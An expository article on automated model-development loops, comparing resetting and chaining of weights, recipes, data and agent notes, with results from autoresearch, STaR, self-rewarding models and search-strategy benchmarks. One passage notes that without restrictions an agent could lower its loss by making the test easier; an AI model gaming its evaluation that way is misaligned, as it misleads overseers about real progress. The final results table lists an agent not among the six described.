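# Fixed baselines and compounding winners in automated model development

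## What a training loop carries from one round to the next

Automated model development uses software to propose, train and test changes to a machine-learning model, with little human work between tests. The software runs in a loop. In each round, it proposes changes, trains one or more candidates that contain them, scores the candidates, and determines what carries over to the next round. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Google, Microsoft and other companies have run such loops for years under the name AutoML (automated machine learning), mostly using random variation or evolutionary algorithms to pick the changes. In 2026 loops, an AI agent (a language model that writes code, runs it and reads the results) often picks the changes.

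Each round can start from a frozen reference or from the incumbent. A frozen reference is a model or training set-up that stays unchanged so that later rounds can return to it. The incumbent is the best candidate the loop has adopted so far, and promotion is the decision to make a candidate the new incumbent. Returning to the frozen reference is called resetting, and building on the incumbent is called chaining. Winners compound under chaining because each one builds on those before it, so the tenth winner includes the previous nine.

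### Basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Training from scratch starts with random weights, while fine-tuning starts with weights from earlier training and adjusts them further, usually on far less data. The recipe is the code, data and settings that turn starting weights into a trained model.

To choose between candidates, the loop needs a validation score, measured on data the candidates did not train on. A loop that picks the best validation score a few hundred times will also pick up quirks of that data. A held-out test guards against this because nobody uses its results to choose between candidates during the search. Bespoke Labs built its AutoResearchExam benchmark around the distinction between validation and test scores. Agents work on 29 machine-learning tasks for 24 hours and see only validation scores, while a hidden test measures how quickly they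 make real progress.

A random seed is a number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing the seed gives a slightly different model from the same recipe, and even rerunning an identical command can do so. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote nanochat, a small open codebase for training language models. According to the notes to its *Leaderboard*, he ran one command seven times and got scores between 0.251 and 0.268 on CORE, a combined measure over 22 evaluations. Three of the seven runs missed the target of 0.2565.

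### Starting point and comparison point

A training loop has a starting point, which each round builds on, and a comparison point, which each candidate's score is judged against. These are separate choices, though people often confuse them because the incumbent serves as both in the simplest loop. Each can stay fixed or change between rounds, and all four combinations make sense.

| | Compare with the frozen reference | Compare with the incumbent |
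|---|---|---|
| **Start from the frozen reference** | An engineer tries twenty learning rates, each on the same unmodified recipe, and scores each against that recipe. | Every month a team fine-tunes the original base model on the latest data, and releases the result only if it beats the model now in service. |
| **Start from the incumbent** | Agents build on one another's successful edits, and count all gains from a score fixed before the search began. | An agent edits the best training script so far, and keeps the edit only if it beats that script. |

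The starting point limits what a candidate can contain, so a candidate that starts from the frozen reference includes none of the earlier winners unless somebody adds them back. The comparison point determines what the reported number means. If *s*₀ is the score of the frozen reference and *s*ₜ is the score of the incumbent after round *t*, with higher scores better, then comparing with the previous incumbent gives *s*ₜ − *s*ₜ₋₁, the gain from this round, and comparing with the frozen reference gives *s*ₜ − *s*₀, the gain since the project began. If the promotion rule tolerates small losses, every round can pass against the previous incumbent while the gain since the project began turns negative.

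*Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a loop in which agents' later edits draw on earlier ones, while gains are measured against a fixed baseline for each task. On one task, which limits the finished model to 16 megabytes and its training to ten minutes on eight GPUs, the baseline is a public leaderboard score of 1.0810. On another, it is a CORE score of 0.1618 from running the unmodified recipe on the project's own machines. The second kind of baseline gives a cleaner comparison because both scores come from the same hardware.

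A fixed baseline also lets outsiders compare searches that were run separately. Prime Intellect had many AI models try to speed up the training of one small language model, and reported their results against the same baseline, a tuned entry that the task's public leaderboard had accepted at 3,250 training steps. Anthropic similarly reports the gains of its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that look for ways to make models safer, as a share of the gap between a baseline and perfect performance.

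A training loop can use more than one comparison point. Many loops test candidates against the incumbent to decide which to promote, and report progress against the frozen reference.

### Four kinds of inheritance

"Starting from the incumbent" is still ambiguous, because a round can inherit several things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of systems that improve AI systems, lists inheritance among the features for describing them, along with update targets, feedback and external control. Four kinds of inheritance matter for a training loop.

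The most literal kind of inheritance is of weights. Each candidate continues training from the last winner's weights, as in self-rewarding language models, where a model grades its own answers and the next version trains on the grades. The candidate inherits everything the last winner learned, along with any damage it suffered, and the two are hard to separate.

A loop that passes on the recipe gives the next round a set of instructions. A person can read them, compare two versions line by line, and remove one change to see its effect.

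Training data is part of the recipe, but a loop can add data for many rounds without changing the code, so it helps to track data separately. In *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that improve a model's data, its training program and the software around it, one agent kept a numbered log of its decisions while training a model to fix software bugs. At decision 12, the agent doubled a set of short demonstrations from 512 records to 1,024 and kept the rest of the recipe the same. The resulting model solved 8 of 30 validation tasks, and the agent went back to decision 11, discarding the larger data set but keeping what the first eleven decisions had settled.

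Loops also carry notes from one round to the next. Agents decide what to try partly by reading logs, leaderboards and one another's findings. Autoloop, a tool from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, stores its history, lessons and priorities as readable text on a dedicated branch of the code repository, where a person can inspect or edit them. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, the agents post to a shared forum and upload code for each other. Notes are easy to overlook when resetting a loop. Even if an engineer restores the original weights and script, an agent that has read "smaller batches helped" will try smaller batches early on. This is useful for most purposes, but it means that two runs whose agents have read that note are not independent evidence that smaller batches help.

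A loop can reset one of the four and chain another, and the best-known small example does exactly that.

### Autoresearch, step by step

In March 2026 Karpathy published *autoresearch*, a code repository that lets an AI agent improve the training of a small language model overnight on a single GPU. The agent may not change prepare.py, which downloads the data, builds the tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model) and contains the evaluation. It may change anything in train.py, which holds the model, the optimizer and the training loop. The human edits program.md, which contains plain-language instructions to the agent.

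1. The agent picks an idea in the light of its earlier results and edits train.py. The edit might change the batch size, the number of layers or the optimizer.
2. The script trains a new model for five minutes of clock time, not counting start-up and compilation.
3. The fixed evaluation code measures validation loss on text outside the training data.
4. If the loss is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit, and the edited script becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the agent restores the previous script.
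5. The agent starts again. At about twelve experiments an hour, it gets through roughly a hundred in a night.

The loss is in bits per byte. For a validation text of *B* bytes, made up of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, it is

−(1/*B*) × Σ log₂ *p*(*x*ᵢ | all earlier tokens),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A value of 1.0 means that the model could in principle compress each eight-bit byte of the text to one bit. Because the sum is divided by bytes and not by tokens, the measure does not depend on the size of the model's vocabulary.

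The restrictions on the agent matter as much as its freedom, because without them the easiest way to lower the loss would be to make the test easier. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses the same set-up as a test task and lists the restrictions. The agent may not change the time budget, the amount of evaluation text, the scoring function or the data files, and it may not install new software. A run that crashes, exceeds the time limit or prints no readable score counts as a failure, unless the cause is an obvious bug with a quick fix.

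Kept edits to the training recipe compound from round to round. After twenty kept edits, the script contains all twenty, and the agent tries the twenty-first on top of them. The weights do not carry over, because each experiment is a complete training run and the search does not use the resulting model after scoring it. The training data stays frozen. The agent's notes carry over, since it learns from its earlier experiments.

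Later models never receive the weights from earlier training runs, so an unlucky run cannot harm them through its weights. A lucky run can still do harm by making a useless edit look good enough to stay in the script. An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement's *autoresearch* (2026), an explainer on the project, points out that the design includes neither a held-out test nor an analysis of variance between runs, so the loop has no built-in way to catch such an edit afterwards.

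The five-minute limit makes experiments on one machine comparable whatever the agent changes, but it also favours recipes that learn quickly over recipes that would do better after a day of training. When the software company Red Hat (2026) ran the loop, its agent found that smaller batches consistently beat larger models, because they allowed more training steps within the limit.

### Reported results

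Karpathy's own headline result comes from about 700 experiments over two days. Kahn reports that the agent found 20 improvements. The search used a 12-layer model, but the same changes also helped a 24-layer one. On the nanochat leaderboard, which records the time needed to train a model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 on eight GPUs, they cut the record from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. Karpathy repeated the final run five times and got an average CORE score of 0.2690, above the 0.2565 target. The leaderboard result is better evidence than any score from the search because it comes from a different model size and a different measure.

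Karpathy wrote on Hacker News that a second round brought the time down to 1.65 hours. Before that round, he had changed the instructions so that the agent would look for ideas in modded-nanogpt, an existing project on fast training. The agent produced the usual tuning and also new architecture code, some of which helped. So the second round started from the first round's recipe and, through the new instructions, also drew on other people's work.

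*Autoresearch*, by the research team of the advertising group WPP, describes repeating the exercise in a single overnight run with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent. The run included 70 experiments, improved time to GPT-2 by 11.26% and cost $61.69 in model fees. The closeness to Karpathy's 11% is probably a coincidence, since one search was ten times as long as the other.

Results for other runs are in validation loss, and the percentages look much smaller. Red Hat's agent ran 198 experiments in about a day, kept 29 edits, and lowered the loss by 2.3%, from 0.995 to 0.972. SkyPilot, an open-source tool for running jobs on many machines, gave an agent 16 GPUs for eight hours, and about 910 experiments lowered the loss by 2.87%, from 1.003 to 0.974. Loss falls more and more slowly as training proceeds, so a recipe with a slightly lower final loss can reach the old loss much sooner.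 These percentages therefore can't be compared directly with the 11%, and they don't show that the two agents did worse.

Even two scores in bits per byte may not be comparable if they come from different GPUs. Red Hat ran the unmodified script on two types of GPU and got 0.995 on the faster one and 1.104 on the slower, a difference nearly five times as large as its agent's total gain in a day. SkyPilot's agent noticed that identical recipes scored about 0.005 lower on the faster of its two GPU types, more than the whole reported gain from the last 500 or so experiments (0.977 to 0.974). The agent moved its confirmation runs to the faster machines during the search, so some of that late progress may be due to the hardware.

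The individual steps are small as well. Red Hat's 29 kept edits lowered the loss by an average of 0.0008 each, and the basic loop keeps an edit on the basis of a single run, so some of them may have lowered it only by chance. A later edit may also have made an earlier one redundant. Because the agent tested each edit only on top of the previous ones, the log can't show which edits could be removed from the final script without raising the loss.

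Autoresearch can retrain from scratch every five minutes because its model is tiny. A loop around a large model can't discard weeks of training that often, and resetting what agents know will be hard if they share notes across months. The builder of each new loop has to decide which of the weights, recipe, data and notes to reset, which to carry forward, and how often to go back to the frozen reference.

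## Choosing which weights to train from

Autoresearch trains every candidate from random weights, but a loop built around a large language model usually has to choose which existing weights to start from. Many such loops use iterated self-training, in which the current model generates training data each round, a filter keeps the best of it, and the loop fine-tunes a model on that data. The fine-tuning can start from the original model (resetting) or from the previous round's model (chaining).

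Either procedure can train on data from only the newest round or from every round so far. That makes four combinations, and a fair comparison of starting weights has to use the same data policy for both procedures.

Resetting the weights doesn't throw away the loop's progress, because the last round's model wrote the new data and a better model writes better data. *SELF* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a model that criticises and rewrites its own answers, then trains on the rewrites. With the same number of prompts, three rounds of resetting gave 29.64% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, compared with 28.40% when the first model wrote all the data in one go.

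### Resetting in STaR and ReST-EM

The pattern for resetting comes from STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2022. STaR teaches a model to reason using problems that have answers but no worked solutions.

1. The current model writes a worked solution to each problem. In the first round, a few worked examples in the prompt show it how.
2. The loop keeps the solutions that reach the right answer.
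3. Where the model failed, the loop gives it the right answer as a hint and lets it try again. If the new solution reaches the answer, the loop keeps it and deletes the hint.
4. The loop fine-tunes the original model on the solutions from this round.
5. The resulting model goes back to step 1.

Zelikman and colleagues went back to the original model in step 4 to avoid overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. STaR doesn't need data from earlier rounds because each round goes through the whole problem set again.

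In 2023 Singh and colleagues introduced ReST-EM, a simpler version of the procedure whose two steps are named after the expectation-maximisation algorithm in statistics. In the expectation step, the current model writes many answers to each input and the loop keeps those with a high enough reward. In the maximisation step, the loop fine-tunes the original model on those answers. Salemi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation*, applied this to a model that writes in the style of a particular user. They sampled 32 outputs per input and kept at most ten, so that easy inputs would not crowd out hard ones. They ran three rounds, starting each from a fresh checkpoint (a saved set of weights).

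### Chaining in self-rewarding models

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, built a chain of four models, M0 to M3.

1. M0 is Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model with no fine-tuning.
2. M1 is M0 after fine-tuning on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer.
3. M1 writes four answers to each new prompt and grades each answer three times. The loop averages the grades, pairs the best answer with the worst, and trains M1 on 3,964 such pairs. The result is M2.
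4. M2 writes and grades answers in the same way, and the loop trains it on 6,942 new pairs to get M3.

The last two steps use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred M1's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo on 9.94% of the prompts in AlpacaEval 2.0, M2's on 15.38% and M3's on 20.44%. The gains covered most kinds of instruction, but not mathematics or logical reasoning. The chain worked for three steps, but we can't tell from these results whether M3 would have been better or worse if it had started from M0 or M1.

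Chaining is still in use. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) carries both a student and a teacher model from round to round and gives them new problems each time, with repeats of earlier ones removed. *EVO-WAM* (2026), on models that predict video and robot actions together, continues from the last round's weights but trains on the original data plus the data from all rounds so far. It includes the older data to keep the examples varied and limit how far the training distribution shifts between updates.

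### Direct comparisons

*Interactive Evolution* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports the comparison that covers the most tasks. Its method, ENVISIONS, trains a model to write code or formal statements, which are executed to check which answers are right. With Llama 2 Chat 7B, the runs lasted five rounds on web tasks, ten on mathematics and eight on logic. Resetting gave an average score of 58.69 over eight tasks, compared with 53.32 for continuing from the last checkpoint. The gap was 11.5 points in logic, 7.2 on web tasks and 2.5 in mathematics.

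*LLM2LLM* (Lee, Wattanawong et al., 2024) found a still larger gap on one task. Its loop starts from a small data set, here 100 examples. A student model trains on it, and a teacher model writes new examples similar to those the student got wrong. After ten rounds, the student that restarted from Llama 2 7B each round scored 23.75% on GSM8K, and the one that kept its weights scored 14.71%. On CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions about court rulings, the scores were 64.50% and 60.50%.

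The students in this comparison trained on different data. On GSM8K, the resetting loop produced 471 new examples and the continuing loop 230. The continuing loop probably produced fewer because a student that has trained on the same 100 examples ten times gets few of them wrong, which leaves the teacher few mistakes to work from. So the nine-point difference reflects the whole loop, including the data it generated, and the effect of the starting weights alone may be smaller.

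The comparison by Salemi and colleagues covers a single round. A model that started from an earlier fine-tuned checkpoint reached 96% of the score of one that started from the base model. But that checkpoint, which had been trained on reasoning written by another model, scored slightly lower on average than a model fine-tuned without any reasoning. The result shows that starting from a weak intermediate model can make the next one worse, but it provides little evidence about continuing from a winner.

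### Starting weights or old data?

Lu and colleagues varied the data as well as the weights. On GSM8K, the base model scored 24.49%. Resetting and training on the data from all rounds gave 27.67%. Continuing on the data from all rounds gave 27.22%, and continuing on the newest data alone, the simplest form of chaining, gave 24.87%. Keeping the old data therefore accounts for 2.35 of the 2.80 points between resetting and the simplest form of chaining, and the starting weights account for 0.45. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so 0.45 points is about six questions, and a score near 27% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. On these numbers, resetting had no clear advantage once the loop kept its old data.

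The number of rounds in the comparison is less clear. The 27.67% for resetting matches the one-round result elsewhere in the paper, where three rounds reach 29.64%. If the comparison stopped after one round, the old data was mostly the seed set, in which GPT-4 had written criticisms and corrected answers. Continuing without that set would have meant dropping the best data in the loop.

In ENVISIONS, the starting weights mattered more than the old data. Xu and colleagues tested a version that resets the weights but trains only on the newest data. It scored 56.70, which is 1.99 points below the full method but still 3.38 points above continuing from the latest weights, so most of the full method's advantage remained without the old data.

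In a third result, adding data from earlier rounds lowered the final score. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built I-SHEEP, in which a model writes instructions and answers, grades them itself, and trains on those it grades highly. They compared three versions on Qwen-1.5 72B with IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as a word limit. After three rounds, training the base model on the newest data gave 41.22% (223 of 541 prompts), continuing from the last model on the newest data gave 38.63% (209), and training the base model on data from all rounds gave 37.52% (203). After two rounds the order was reversed, and training the base model on all the data came first at 39.00%, so chance may explain much of the ranking.

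The table sets out the four combinations. None of the methods filled every cell.

| Method and test | Reset, all data | Reset, newest data | Continue, all data | Continue, newest data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENVISIONS, eight tasks | 58.69 | 56.70 | 53.32 | – |
| LLM2LLM, GSM8K | 23.75 | – | 14.71 | – |
| LLM2LLM, CaseHOLD | 64.50 | – | 60.50 | – |
| SELF, GSM8K | 27.67 | – | 27.22 | 24.87 |
| I-SHEEP, IFEval, round 3 | 37.52 | 41.22 | – | 38.63 |

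Wherever two cells in the same table row share a data policy, resetting scores higher, by 0.45 to 9 points. Keeping old data helps in some cases and hurts in others. A plausible reason is that old data is worth keeping when there is evidence of its quality other than the model's own judgment. ENVISIONS runs each solution to check whether it works, and SELF's seed set came from a much stronger model. I-SHEEP's early data came from the weakest model in the loop, and only that model graded it.

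Two things may exaggerate the lead of resetting. These teams all used resetting in their own methods and presumably chose their training settings to suit it. Continuing may need a lower learning rate or fewer steps per round, since the model has already learned much of what it can from the data. Most of the models are also small and from 2023, and nobody has published the same four-way test on a current frontier model.

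### Why continuing can hurt

Lee and colleagues suggest that continued training overfits to the small seed set. The amount of repetition supports this explanation. If a loop continues from the previous weights for ten rounds and trains on all its data each time, the final model has been trained on the first round's examples ten times, compared with once for a model that resets in round ten. But the continued model has also had more training in total, so the comparisons above can't separate the harm of repeated examples from the harm of too many steps.

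Continuing on the newest data alone avoids the repetition but risks forgetting, in which training on new material damages skills that the new material doesn't exercise. Lu and colleagues kept their seed data in every round because the model might otherwise lose the ability to criticise its own answers, on which the loop depends. Replaying old data protects old skills but adds to overfitting, so a loop that continues from the previous weights needs a suitable amount of replay, while a loop that resets can include the old data once per round without further replay.

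A network may also lose some of its ability to learn. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2020), Ash and Adams trained some image classifiers on part of a data set and then on all of it, and others on all of it from random weights. Both groups fitted the training data, but the warm-started networks did worse on new images. Ash and Adams repaired most of the damage by shrinking the weights towards zero and adding a little noise before continuing. Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of tasks in sequence for *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). By the end, standard networks learned new tasks no better than a shallow network.

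These experiments differ considerably from a loop that fine-tunes a language model three or ten times. The closest evidence from language models concerns pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer and colleagues compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, a small open model, after instruction tuning. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Their explanation is that the longer a model is pretrained, the more damage a given change to its weights does. Long chains of fine-tuning could plausibly have a similar effect, though the experiment didn't test that. Resetting has a limit too, because if the original model is itself overtrained, every round starts from weights that are hard to improve.

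Resetting the weights does not protect against faults in the data either. In I-SHEEP, where every round started from the base model, the 72B model's IFEval score rose until round five and fell in round six. Its score on MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, fell from 7.97 in round three to 5.45 in round four, probably because the generated data contained only single exchanges. Other traits can pass from model to model through text alone. In *Break Step* (2026), vocabulary became less varied over generations that reused the same sampling noise, even though each generation started from fresh base weights.

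### The cost of ten rounds

Whether continuing takes less compute, as people often argue, depends mainly on the data policy. Suppose a loop runs for ten rounds and produces 10,000 examples in each. Training on 10,000 examples takes one GPU-hour, and writing and checking them takes four.

| Procedure | Training, GPU-hours | Total, GPU-hours | Training runs in which the final model saw round 1's data |
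|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, all data | 55 | 95 | 1 |
| Reset, newest data | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Continue, all data | 55 | 95 | 10 |
| Continue, newest data | 10 | 50 | 1 |
| Continue on newest data for nine rounds, then reset once on all data | 19 | 59 | 1 |

The 55 is 1 + 2 + … + 10, since round *t* trains on *t* batches. Over *T* rounds, training on all the data takes *T*(*T* + 1)/2 batches, and training on only the newest data takes *T*. These totals are the same whichever weights each round starts from, because loading the original model from disk takes no longer than loading the last one. Continuing from the last model saves compute only if it lets the loop skip old data, and skipping old data risks the forgetting that Lu and colleagues saw.

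The last row is a compromise in which the chained models only generate data, and the final model is trained in a single run from the original weights. It costs 18% more than the cheapest options in the table. The published comparisons don't include it, so its quality is unknown.

The example assumes that each round adds the same amount of data, but the amount depends on which examples the loop expands. Lee and colleagues let the teacher write new examples only from mistakes on the *n* seed examples, which limits the data after *j* rounds to *n*(1 + *j* *p*), where *p* is the largest share of seed examples the student gets wrong in any round. If the teacher could also expand examples it had written earlier, the data would grow at least as fast as *n*(1 + *q*)ʲ, where *q* is the smallest share of all examples the student gets wrong in any round. If *p* and *q* are both one half, ten rounds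 give at most 6 times the seed data when the teacher expands only seed examples, and at least about 58 times when it expands all of them. On GSM8K, expanding all examples produced 4,302 new examples instead of 471, and accuracy was 18.32% instead of 23.75%. A loop that resets and retrains on everything should therefore tightly limit what it adds.

### Reinforcement learning and its reference model

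The case for continuing from the previous round's weights is much stronger in reinforcement learning, where a model tries answers, receives a reward for each, and shifts towards those that scored well. The model learns from answers it has just written, and answers from an earlier version become less useful as it changes. Most of what a round achieves is therefore in the weights, and starting again from the original model means repeating that work. Ten rounds of 200 steps take 2,000 steps if each continues from the last. If every round started from the original model and first had to retrace the earlier rounds, the total would be 200 × (1 + 2 + ... + 10), or 11,000 steps.

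Reinforcement learning for language models usually has its own protection against drift. The training maximises

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer from the model π in training, *r* is the reward, and π_ref is a reference model whose weights do not change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π_ref), is the average of log[π(*y* | *x*)/π_ref(*y* | *x*)] over answers that π writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as π moves away. The number β sets the price of moving away. The reference model here is neither a starting point nor a comparison point for scores, although all three are often the same model in the first round.

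For a given prompt, the model that maximises this objective is

π\*(*y* | *x*) = π_ref(*y* | *x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*(*x*),

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one. The starting weights do not appear. As long as the reference stays fixed, a reset run and a chained run have the same target, and the starting weights only affect how close each gets in the time available.

The target changes if the loop replaces the reference with the latest model after each round. Suppose each round reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same. The second round then multiplies the probabilities by exp(*r*/β) again, and after *k* rounds the result is

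π₀(*y* | *x*) × exp(*k* × *r*(*x*, *y*)/β) / *Z*ₖ(*x*),

where π₀ is the original model and *Z*ₖ again makes the probabilities add up to one. This is what a single round would give with a penalty of β/*k*. Take two answers that the original model finds equally likely, with rewards that differ by exactly β. After one round the better answer is about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and after ten rounds with a moving reference it is about 22,000 times as likely. Real training stops well short of the optimum, but the direction is the same: each round looks cautious against its own reference while the total drift has no fixed limit.

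A fixed reference has the opposite fault, because it eventually leaves the model no room to improve. Xu and colleagues argue that methods of this kind must continue from the last checkpoint to keep improving, and that this is one of the main reasons they did worse than ENVISIONS. With the 7B model, their version of self-rewarding training averaged 44.22 on the eight tasks, compared with 58.69 for ENVISIONS. The two methods also differ in their loss functions and in how they start up, so the gap can't be attributed to the weights alone.

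In 2025 Liu and colleagues at Nvidia proposed a middle course in *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps. In a run that long, the penalty can dominate the objective and shrink the updates. So they periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, without changing the weights of the model in training. They also cleared the optimizer's state, the running averages of past gradients that help set the size of each update.

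Liu and colleagues call this a reset of the reference, but here it counts as a form of chaining because the reference moves forward to the latest model. Its advantage over replacing the reference every round is that the engineer decides when to update it and can first check that the progress is real. *On-Policy Self-Training* also moves the reference forward, but continuously. Its teacher is a moving average of the student's weights over many training steps, so a change in the student reaches the teacher only if it persists across batches.

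Training can "continue" from earlier weights in several ways, with or without the optimizer's state. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), on speech recognition in Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, warns that two jobs of 20,000 steps generally do not equal one of 40,000. A restart can change the optimizer's state, the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data, and the second job may start from the first job's best checkpoint instead of its last. The project therefore logs each continuation as a separate experiment and states its starting weights. A loop that chains rounds should do the same, because nobody could repeat the chain without that record.

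### What agents choose

When AI agents run the training, they mostly continue from an earlier checkpoint rather than retrain from the base model. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave agents written procedures for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and logging. The agents then worked on PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which an agent has ten hours and one GPU to improve a small base model on a given test. A language model labelled what agents running on GPT-5.4 did in each round. They continued from an earlier checkpoint 322 times and retrained from the base model 133 times, so they continued in about 71% of these cases.

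Yu and colleagues attribute this to the time limit, since continuing from the best checkpoint is the quickest way to try an idea. Agents given the written procedures averaged 26.94, compared with 23.21 for agents with only a command line. The developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the same models averaged 51.14. The agents' averages include both kinds of starting weights, so they don't show which worked better.

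The closest evidence on whether continued training improves results comes from cautious continuation, with fewer steps or a lower learning rate. This led to an improvement in 5 of 119 cases, while changing the template that formats the model's input did so in 7 of 31. The comparison isn't quite fair to continuing, because an agent making small adjustments to its best checkpoint has less left to gain than one that has just found a formatting error. Even so, the low success rate makes cautious continuation a poor use of a ten-hour budget.

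The habit is also risky because a checkpoint, like an edit in autoresearch, can win by luck. Unless the agent checks a winning checkpoint before promoting it, it may use its remaining hours to train from weights that are no better than the previous ones. Retraining once from the base model, with the final data and settings, would show whether the chain of checkpoints had added anything beyond what the data alone could.

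## Choosing which recipe to change next

A loop that trains every candidate from scratch has no starting weights to choose, but it still has to choose which earlier recipe to change. This could be the original, the incumbent or any other version the loop has kept. Search strategies differ mainly in how they make this choice.

| Strategy | Recipe that gets the next change |
|---|---|
| Single changes | Always the original |
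| Greedy search | Always the incumbent |
| Tree search | Any earlier version, under a rule that favours high scores and sometimes also versions with few attempts so far |
| Archive search | Any working version so far, with good scorers more likely |
| Population search | A member of a small, changing set, sometimes with an idea from a second member |
| Chains with restarts | The best version in one of several separate greedy searches, any of which can start again when it stalls |

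The boundaries are loose, since an archive that records the parent of each version is also a tree. Greedy search is the easiest to write down:

```
best = original
repeat until the budget runs out:
    child = change(best)
    if score(child) > score(best):
        best = child
return best
```

Archive search keeps versions that greedy search throws away:

```
archive = [original]
repeat until the budget runs out:
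    parent = choose(archive)    # good scorers more often, but any version can come up
    child = change(parent)
    if child works:
        add child and its score to archive
return the best scorer in archive
```

Old scripts take up almost no storage. The main drawback of keeping an archive is that each experiment run on a weaker version leaves one fewer for the best version.

### When one change depends on another

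Suppose the original recipe scores 50 points. Change A adds 1 point. Change C loses 0.5 points on its own but adds 1 point once A is in place.

| Recipe | Score |
|---|---|
| Original | 50.0 |
| Original + A | 51.0 |
| Original + C | 49.5 |
| Original + A + C | 52.0 |

A loop that tests single changes against the original keeps A, rejects C and ends at 51, however often it repeats the tests. A greedy search reaches 52 if it tries C after adopting A. If it tries C before A, it rejects C and may never try it again, especially if the agent's notes list C as a failure.

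*GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports four searches on Karpathy's autoresearch script, one greedy and three that kept a population. In one of the population searches, the agent's second experiment increased the model from 8 layers to 9. The loss got worse because the bigger model trained too little with the large default batches. Between experiments 17 and 35, the agent found that halving the batch size and adjusting the learning-rate schedule helped the 8-layer model. At experiment 37 it tried 9 layers again with the smaller batches, and the loss fell by 0.0027.

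Building on winners can trap a search at a local best, a recipe that no single change improves although better recipes exist. Suppose the original recipe scores 50, change A adds 1 point, and change B adds 3, but the two together add only 0.5. A greedy search that tries A first adopts it and reaches 51. Adding B then lowers the score to 50.5, so the search rejects B, even though testing B on the original recipe would have given 53.

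Two changes may also help only as a pair. If D and E each lower the incumbent's score by 0.5 points but together raise it by 2, greedy search rejects both. The agent could propose them together, but 100 possible changes make 4,950 pairs, and it has little reason to pick this pair unless it understands why D and E work together. An archive keeps the version with D, so a later round can add E to it.

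### Older remedies

Researchers in evolutionary search worked on these problems long before language models could edit code. One remedy is to restart the search when progress stops. In *A Restart CMA Evolution Strategy With Increasing Population Size*, Auger and Hansen (2005) used a method that samples candidates around a moving centre. Each restart begins elsewhere with twice as many candidates per round, which makes the search less likely to settle in the nearest local optimum.

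Real and colleagues (2019) introduced ageing evolution in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*. Each step draws a random sample from a population of network designs, mutates the best design in the sample and adds the result to the population. It then removes the oldest member rather than the worst. A design that scored well by luck therefore dies out unless its descendants also score well when trained from scratch.

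Population-based training, which Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains many networks at once. At intervals, the weaker networks copy the weights and settings of the stronger ones, then alter the settings slightly. The method is greedy because it selects settings by their results over the next short interval. It may cut the learning rate too early, since this lowers the loss immediately, even when a higher rate would have produced a better network in the end. To counter this, Dalibard and Jaderberg (2021) proposed a version that also takes into account how fast networks are improving.

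### Six agents on the same tasks

AI research agents usually differ in their tools, prompts and search strategy, so it is hard to judge strategy alone from their published scores. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) gave six agents the same language model (GPT-5.4), code editor and budget, but kept each agent's own method of choosing what to try next.

- Autoresearch is greedy.
- The AI Scientist v1 writes a batch of ideas at the start and tests each in its own chain, so no idea builds on another's result. It comes closest to always returning to the original.
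- The AI Scientist v2 is a tree search that always extends the best version in the current stage, and it keeps a journal of what worked and failed.
- AIDE is a tree search that usually improves the best working version and sometimes repairs a broken one.
- AIRA is a tree search whose selection rule adds a bonus for versions it has tried less often.
- OpenEvolve keeps several separate populations that exchange their best programs from time to time.

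The benchmark has 18 tasks from ten areas of machine learning, including fairness, privacy and continual learning. In each task, the agent tries to improve a published method. It gets 100 steps per run, and each step executes the task's validation command once. Each agent does three runs on each task, for a total of 324 runs. The agents see only validation scores. At the end of a run, the software takes the version with the best validation score and evaluates it on a held-out test.

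The score for a task is

max(0, (*p*_agent − *p*_baseline) / |*p*_best − *p*_worst|),

where *p*_agent and *p*_baseline are the test results of the agent's version and the original, and *p*_best and *p*_worst are the best and worst possible results. Raising accuracy from 60% to 70% scores 0.1, and any loss scores zero. Three tasks have no worst possible result, so Zou and colleagues used the baseline in its place, which puts those tasks on a more generous scale.

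They also split the tasks into nine "dense" ones, where improvements seemed easy to find, and nine "sparse" ones.

| Agent | All 18 tasks | Dense tasks | Sparse tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveSearch | 0.208 | 0.345 | 0.071 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 0.193 | 0.318 | 0.067 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.349 | 0.035 |
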